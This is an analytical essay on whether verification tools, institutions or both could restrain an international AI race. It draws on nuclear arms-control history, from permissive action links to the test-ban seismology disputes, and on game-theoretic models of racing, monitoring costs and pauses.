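Some tools need no agreement between rivals. One is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons already sent to the alliance's commands and those yet to be sent, for both American and allied forces. Kennedy chose one of the alternatives in a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, who later wrote with York that the arms race had no technical solution.

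Wiesner's two positions are compatible, because the locks addressed a different danger. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, American officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Such a lock helps its owner whatever a rival does, so the United States could install it without a treaty and without knowing whether the Soviet Union had done the same.

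The United States could benefit from Soviet locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, as well as from its own. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviets on these locks as a precedent for making a competitor safer to protect oneself. The same reasoning could apply to helping China with AI safety, since an AI accident there might harm Americans.

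But there is little reason to think the locks reduced the pressure to race. They made unauthorised use less likely, but both countries still had the same reasons to build more weapons. The locks may even have removed a reason for restraint. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies because he worried about the weapons' security, and according to the National Security Archive, the halt lasted until plans for the locks were under way. An AI safeguard could have a similar effect if it led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Releasing the model might be right if the safeguard worked, but it would not slow the race.

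### What the advocates concede about political will

None of these authors thinks tools are enough. Brundage and colleagues say in a footnote that being able to verify developers' claims would not be sufficient on its own, and that governments and standards bodies must also align developers' incentives with the public interest. Amodo expects technical tools to work alongside audits, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Dong calls it naive to believe verification can completely take politics out of technology, because people still have to decide where to draw red lines.

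Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from key decision-makers, and list building that support as a priority for future work. Petrie and colleagues consider a comprehensive agreement very unlikely unless major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In their simple model, an agreement can hold if its members see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without one, provided that cheating would not make victory too likely and that members do not value victory far above a shared balance of power. Better monitoring can make cheating less promising, but it does little to convince a government that the danger is real.

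Scher and Thiergart suggest that effective verification could be a "catalyst" for agreements. This is plausible for a government that already fears an uncontrolled race but doubts it could catch others cheating. Its officials may see no point in negotiating until they are shown a method that works. A government that expects to win and thinks the risks are small would have no such reason to change its mind.

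## The case that tools and institutions must be designed together

Advocates of verification tools accept that somebody has to act on what the tools show, and many critics accept that an authority needs evidence. A third view holds that tools and institutions must be designed together, because the evidence a tool must provide depends on who will judge it, and an institution's members need ways to show one another that they are keeping the promises it makes.

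Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of AI training runs. If a joint inspectorate may visit any data centre, the chip logs need only be good enough for it to decide where to look. If each country has to decide from the logs alone whether to abandon the agreement, the logs must be nearly conclusive. The inspectorate also depends on the logs, since it can't promise to catch a forbidden run within a week if it receives them once a month.

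Baker (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker thought governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed, but only if they prepared in two ways. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete verification system early, with enough authority and precedent to close its gaps quickly once the political will arrived.

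Past agreements offer some evidence that the choice of inspector and the choice of monitoring tools are linked. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, keeps cameras running at declared nuclear sites. The type of inspector may not explain the difference, though, because states may give international bodies the sites that suit cameras.

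### Why arms control is rare

Much of the theory comes from two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Military spending took about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and rivals could in principle save that money by bargaining. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why they don't, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse because an inspector who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can also see how to attack it.

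In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would expect to lose by cheating. It must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to exploit what it learns, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. The first condition sets a minimum chance of detecting cheating, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal will hold, even though both states would gain from one.

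An invented example shows where the floor on the chance of detection comes from, ignoring that states value the future less than the present. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the state that might arm. A secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60, so the expected gain from cheating is 5. The state loses the deal if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if it fails and the monitors detect it. The expected loss is also 5 when the chance of detection is about 44%, so that is the floor. No deal is possible if any access that gave monitors more than a 30% chance of detection would leave the state open to attack.

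Either a tool or an institution could close this gap. A sensor that detects cheating and reveals little else might raise the ceiling from 30% to 60%. An institution could instead make compliance worth 20 rather than 10, perhaps by offering its members access to markets, which would lower the floor to about 17%. How good the sensor has to be depends on what a cheater would lose, and this is the best theoretical reason for designing the two together.

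The model also implies that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, a deal would be possible however tempting cheating was, even for a weapon that could quickly decide a war. The monitoring state would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than without a deal. This result assumes that the rivals can divide what they are competing for and that they agree on how a conflict would go. Both assumptions may fail for AI if one side is confident of winning outright.

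### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq's dispute with the United States is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

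Even a neutral inspection agency may face this trade-off between transparency and security. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but the CIA reportedly infiltrated their teams.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because civilian factories could switch quickly to military production. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed stocks of war material so low that France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

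The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show that the trade-off can ease. The missiles were carried on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably track. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn too much. In the second round it proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections to inspectors had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. Both the better instrument and this political reassessment contributed to the 1987 treaty.

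Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They chose the cases for variety, and other obstacles were also present.

### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, proposed in 2023 that two features of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how much else inspectors would learn. They compared 24 technologies, and the results broadly followed the pattern below.

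| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: agreements, with satellites doing most of the monitoring | Warships between the wars: agreements that relied on spies |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in what they call the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and a government that let inspectors read that code could expose secrets across its economy and armed forces.

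However, they were writing about AI systems, while most verification proposals concern the chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks large computing clusters sit "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is fairly easy to find because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power and cooling. It is much harder to tell from outside what the cluster is doing, because the same machines may serve commercial customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. Computing therefore scores well on the first variable when inspectors need to know whether a cluster exists, but badly when they need to know how it is used. Computing is also deeply integrated.

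The choice of rule can make compliance easier or harder to verify. A ban on military training runs would require inspectors to tell military work from civilian work. Limiting all training runs above a certain size would remove that need, but it would also restrict civilian research. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the interwar armies. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than limits on military ones, but it would have severely harmed the civilian economy.

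### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that an improvement in one part of AI verification can worsen another. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical secretariat monitor them. AI companies would keep tamper-evident records, and the secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress without capping it. Daley assumes that both countries want such warning. The trouble could then develop as follows:

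1. China, say, fears that the records will reveal more than compliance. They might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips, especially if American analysts combine them with satellite pictures and hiring data. China therefore restricts what it hands over.
2. With less data, the United States is less sure that China has declared every large run.
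3. Opponents of the agreement in Washington use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Instruments can help to estimate the chance of missing a violation, but politicians decide how much risk is tolerable, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives China's fear of spying.

Better technology does not necessarily break this loop. AI that helps analysts find a hidden training run also helps them work out a laboratory's secrets from innocent records, including old ones they have kept. Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that improved monitoring does not always make arms control easier. A country deciding what to disclose today must allow for what a rival's future AI systems could infer from it.

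In Coe and Vaynman's model, the required chance of detection depends on the temptation to cheat, whereas in Daley's loop it can also rise because politicians exploit doubt. But if each new demand is smaller than the last, the two countries will settle on a somewhat stricter standard and still have an agreement. Daley explains why the loop might exist but doesn't estimate how strong it would be.

### Filterability

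Daley's main remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability: evidence of compliance should be separable, by technical and institutional means, from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected country should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore its secrets. A technical body would measure how much information each device leaks, including after repeated questions and in combination with other data, and would limit how long anyone could store the results.

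Daley also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under assumptions the parties agreed on in advance, and to publish how uncertain their conclusions are. Opponents would then find it harder to produce a new engineering objection whenever an agreement came close. He hopes only to slow the loop. He calls it conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing could be filterable against a determined state, and no filter on official inspections can limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

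A device for checking nuclear warheads is one example of a filter. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to confirm that a weapon awaiting dismantlement is genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a detector. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival times reveal what the object contains. The full pattern might also reveal the weapon's design, so the device blocks every signal outside two agreed time windows and displays only a count on a row of lights. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps inspectors from working out the design from the count.

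In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real weapon, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. It has about 500 simple parts and no digital ones, so both sides can X-ray it for hidden functions. A saboteur could still swap a part at the factory or in transit. Kowitt and colleagues leave it to treaty negotiators to choose the time windows and decide how the parties will establish where the parts came from, so the tool's specification cannot be final until an institution settles these questions.

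### Is this a third position?

Much of this resembles the familiar claim that tools are helpful but insufficient. The two positions differ on what happens when a tool improves. If tools are merely insufficient, a better monitor always helps a little, and engineers can perfect it before diplomats decide who will use it. Daley's position, which evidence could refute, is that a better monitor can make agreement less likely when nobody has settled who may see its output or how much doubt is acceptable.

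The evidence for it is thin so far. In Coe and Vaynman's cases, better instruments made agreement easier, not harder. Satellites made the first limits on strategic missiles possible, although Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to changes that made military missiles easier to tell from space rockets. The factory sensor helped with the 1987 treaty. There is more evidence for the weaker claim that engineers cannot fully specify a tool without knowing the institution it will serve. The detection floor and the warhead device are both examples.

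Joint design also does little for rivals who don't want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to an agreement before it matters whether they can share information safely. Daley accepts this, writing that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". Coe and Vaynman put more weight on the trade-off, and think domestic hawks obstruct agreements only because no safe inspection would satisfy them. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

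### Could a tool reveal compliance and nothing else?

Daley's loop would not start if a tool could prove compliance without revealing anything else. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such a mechanism "may face no transparency-security tradeoff at all". As Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*, one country runs an agreed program on its secret data and shares only the result, in a form that lets the other country confirm that the right program ran on the right data. Both countries can read the program beforehand to check that it will not store or transmit anything extra, whereas nobody can check what a human inspector will remember.

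Harack concedes that today's commercial versions might not withstand an attack by the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests adding cryptographic commitments, which create a tamper-evident record of what data a computer handled without revealing the data. The country would later bring the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. There, the commitments would show whether it was the original data, and the agreed tests would run in private.

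This would probably reduce the trade-off but not eliminate it, because enough yes-or-no answers might together reveal a laboratory's schedule. A more serious problem is that the proofs cover only the computers a country has declared. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to show that something does not exist, and a government that suspects a secret data centre on a military base may still want to look inside, as the inspectors did with Saddam's palaces.

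The scheme also needs an institution through which the two governments can inspect the hardware together, agree on the tests and decide who runs the shared data centre. Harack and colleagues add that what needs checking depends on how the agreement is enforced. If chips need a licence before a large training run, much of the checking can happen before the run, but an agreement that relies on later penalties needs reliable records of what the chips did. Engineers couldn't finish the hardware until they knew which method the governments had chosen.

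## Whether being able to check a rival removes the reason to race

Advocates and critics of verification tools disagree first about what a side would gain by racing against a rival it knows is holding back.

### Two payoff tables

The tables below use the payoffs from the earlier examples. In each cell, the first number is one side's payoff and the second is its rival's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays more than mutual restraint:

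| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, racing alone pays less than mutual restraint:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Race** | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the first game, a side races even when it is certain its rival will hold back. In the second, a side with that certainty holds back, so if both sides have it, neither races, even though nobody has gained authority over them.

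With these numbers, a side in the assurance game does better by holding back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 80%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better however confident a side is that its rival will hold back. Information can still help there if the game is repeated, as in the earlier ten-month example, but then a side holds back because of how it expects its rival to respond if it races.

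### Which game an AI race resembles

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that a state would race only if it thought superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But if superintelligence would bring that advantage, the race is also dangerous for the state that is winning. A rival that expected to be dominated might attack first. The developers might lose control of a system that could overpower armies, and if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody, including itself, built such a system.

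They also show how a state might build one anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares above all about survival will build the system because that risk is smaller. If inspections cut its estimate of the Chinese risk to 5%, it would hold back.

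*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and everyone gets 0 if nobody builds. If building carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5. That is more than 0, so a side would build even if its rival didn't, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% chance, building alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so a side would rather not build if its rival doesn't. The game changes at a 10% chance, or at 1% for someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good.

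Just past the switch, a side still needs very good evidence that its rival is holding back before it does the same. The post's payoffs imply that a side that sees an 11% chance of catastrophe must be about 90% sure of this, while one that sees a 20% chance need only be about 44% sure. Convincing governments that the danger is greater would therefore lower the standard that monitoring has to meet.

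*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model that includes luck and differences in capability. Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, where racing to victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and luck matters little. According to the paper's formulas, both states race if they think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, they are in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

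When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it. Better information would not help then, because it would only confirm to the leader that the laggard was racing.

Roussel and colleagues believe that loss of control is increasingly seen as harmful, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, since a government can found a safety institute and still think winning is worth the risk. However, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, argued in 2024 that governments worried enough to take safety seriously would also realise that a few months' lag could leave them behind permanently. He thought this would make any agreement unstable, because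 "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence, would be too tempting. Which table fits depends on beliefs inside a few governments and companies, which none of these models measures.

### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

More information can also make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

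A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. What it gets from a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are. With maximum enmity it gets 0, as though losing were as bad as a disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
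| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would raise that chance too little to justify the extra danger. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. Weak teams therefore take big risks, but a weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker.

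When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because any more caution would tempt the second team to skimp on safety and overtake it. This case is the most dangerous because two teams are close in capability more often than they are both weak.

The ranking of the last two cases can reverse when the teams are less hostile. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know their rival's. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. In the table's example, five teams that knew nothing would have a 60% chance of disaster, compared with 0% for two.

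This finding concerns knowledge of a rival's strength. The teams in the model have no agreement to verify, so the finding is a warning about tools that reveal capability in that situation. A published test score might have this effect if two companies learned from it that they were almost level. Proof that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit would reveal much less about who was ahead. This is another reason to want what Daley calls filterability, the separation of compliance from other secrets.

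### What luck changes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less as a number called decisiveness rises. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 55% at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 88% at 10. At infinite decisiveness the leader is certain to win, as in the older model.

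States are more careful when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting safety gives them a smaller advantage. Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, knowing both states' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness is above 6, where luck matters less, and safer when it is below 6. States that know neither capability are never worse off than states that know only their own.

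Whether openness is safe for AI therefore depends partly on the earlier dispute over whether the race has a finish line. Openness about capabilities could be dangerous if small leads compound, because the race is then highly decisive, but it should usually help if laggards catch up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at races in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because a state's own caution does less to protect it. This version is probably closer to AI than the simpler one, since several companies are training and testing powerful models at once.

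The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By the time it learned the truth, in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The false belief may well have started the build-up, but the build-up continued after the belief was corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles.

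### The price of deterring a secret advance

None of the race models so far includes monitoring that the parties must pay for. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when two countries would join a monitored pause and keep to it. Gan imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, and either could secretly start again.

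In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps to the pause, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These numbers combine assumed chances of catastrophe, the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the costs of development. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because racing gives a country more whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6), so each would cheat if nobody were watching.

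The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it is too late to matter. Call its length *w* months. The argument then has five steps:

1. If monitors detect the cheating within the window, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2.
2. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 68%.
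3. If monitoring would expose a cheater at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of escaping for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). This is 68% when *mw* is 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters is 0.383 ÷ *w*.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 times *m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing. The most monitoring that either will pay for is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month.
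5. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months. If it is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

Monitors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time to deter a rational rival, but 68% of secret programmes would then succeed. A cautious defence ministry might find that unacceptable. Reducing this to 10% would require monitoring that cost about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, more than three times what a government gains from cooperating.

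### Why the agreement has a time limit

During the pause the countries' AI stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later in the pause can therefore catch up faster, which shortens the leader's time to respond:

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
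|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay. Cooperation can hold no later than month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months.

If the cost of monitoring is halved, cooperation can hold until month 31.8. The model doesn't apply after that, because the pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so cooperation doesn't necessarily fail then. If the cost is doubled instead, the agreement can't start.

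Slow decisions use up the same time. If a country needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. Cheaper instruments and faster institutions can therefore partly substitute for each other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. Gan's model suggests that an agreement that long would need monitoring to get cheaper or responses to get faster over time.

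The follower in the main example catches up mostly by learning from the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap. Such rivals could not start an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. Reducing the cost of monitoring may therefore matter most in the closest races.

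The countries could also agree to match each other's safety research. Doing so makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, it extends the last date to month 25.5.

### If nobody responds to a finding

Monitoring deters cheating in this model only because detecting a violation leads the other country to restart. If that country did nothing, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating, because the cheater would get 3.2 whether or not it was detected, compared with 2.5 for complying. Even if monitors caught every violation immediately, the expected chance of a response would have to be at least 32% to deter a cheater.

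In the main example, the wronged country's threat to restart is believable because the country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The wronged country would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat is not believable until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

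Fear of AI may not make agreements easy, because it makes restraint more attractive but also makes a threat to resume the race less convincing. Cutting off a cheater's chip supply might avoid this problem by punishing the cheater without another dangerous race. Gan's game doesn't include that option, and someone would need the power to impose it.

### If joining exposes secrets

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the loss of security from transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The following calculation extends Gan's model to include that loss and is not in Gan's paper.

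Suppose that joining reduces each country's security by a fixed amount, whether or not it then complies. At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth 1.64 after subtracting the burden of monitoring, compared with 1.0 for racing. The agreement therefore fails immediately if the security loss is more than about 0.64. A smaller loss shortens the agreement. With a loss of 0.3, cooperation can hold only until about month 12, instead of month 18.9.

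Halving the price of monitoring would raise the highest security cost that countries could tolerate at the start from 0.64 to about 1.07, and free monitoring would raise it to 1.5. If the security cost is above 1.5, cheaper instruments cannot make the agreement work. The instruments would have to expose fewer secrets, or the agreement would have to offer its members more.

### How much weight the model can bear

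Gan presents the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates depend heavily on these assumptions. They also depend on how long the follower has to respond if the leader cheats, which Gan sets at 12 months throughout. If that time shrinks as computing power grows, the last date may come at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

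Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first. The model therefore fits a world in which even a temporary lead is valuable.

Findings in the model are always true and public, so nobody argues over the evidence or acts on a false alarm. The model also covers only one round of decisions. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because each side would have more to lose by cheating.

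Most importantly, racing remains an equilibrium even with affordable monitoring, because each country should still race if it expects the other to. The model gives the conditions under which an agreement could hold, but both countries need some other reason to expect restraint from each other.

The general pattern is more reliable than the dates. All else equal, a shorter window requires more monitoring, and a pause shortens the window if chips accumulate during it.

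### Why companies might race even when they expect to lose by it

The number of competitors also adds to race pressure between companies, and monitoring doesn't address it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

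When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the same puzzle among states, noting that the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe.

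A firm in this position gains little from seeing its rivals more clearly, because it will see that they are racing. The remedies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine mostly need a government. They include having fewer firms, regulating resources and setting up a cautious public project.

However, when there are few firms, a cap on computing power could make the outcome more dangerous, even if a device enforced the cap perfectly. Extra resources allow those firms to spend more on safety as well as speed.

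Having fewer firms isn't always better either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early when being first gives them an advantage, especially if their technologies are closely related. But it can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the others' experiments.

A tool could still help without a new authority by making one firm's commitment to slower and safer development credible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a commitment should lead rivals to slow down as well, and that all the firms may be better off. An outside audit or a hardware limit could make the commitment credible, provided the firm could not quietly remove it when a competitor drew close.

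## How instruments and politics shaped the nuclear test ban

Governments took 38 years, from 1958 to 1996, to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The negotiations are the closest historical case for judging whether instruments or institutions can restrain a race, because scientists' ability to detect secret tests and governments' willingness to stop testing changed at different times.

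The first pressure for a ban came from fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man, and many doctors and biologists warned that tests were spreading radiation worldwide. A ban would also slow the arms race, since designers relied on tests to develop new weapons. But the superpowers disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets thought monitoring without disarmament amounted to espionage.

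### The Geneva experts and the earthquake problem

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but gave way. In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts.

The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder to identify, as Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Distant instruments can detect a deep explosion only by the way it shakes the ground, and earthquakes shake the ground too. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American one of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT).

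The experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. This method requires clear recordings at several stations, so the size of the network depended on how small an explosion governments wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed about 100 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit. The experts did not settle whether such an event would trigger an inspection automatically or whether a government could veto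 the inspection.

The agreed design mattered because Eisenhower had made it a condition of negotiating. Talks began in October 1958, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years. However, the scientists had postponed the political question of who could order an inspection.

### Two readings of the same data

In January 1959 American negotiators announced that new tests in Nevada had shown detection to be much harder than the experts had thought. The agreed network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Scientists from both sides met again that November to examine the data. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth (1998) found from the transcripts that the scientists disagreed along national lines about almost everything, including the quality of an American seismograph.

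One dispute was over how an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* depends on its yield *Y*, in kilotons. The Americans fitted the data with *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets left out some readings, recalculated others and got *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. A one-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, this difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets estimated 3,000.

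In 1962 the political scientist Robert Gilpin accused the Soviet delegation of specious arguments. Barth found no evidence that the Soviets didn't believe what they said, and thought the American delegation was genuinely worried about detection. The data were uncertain enough to support either government's position. Richards and Zavales, judging by later science, found that some of the American estimates were badly wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

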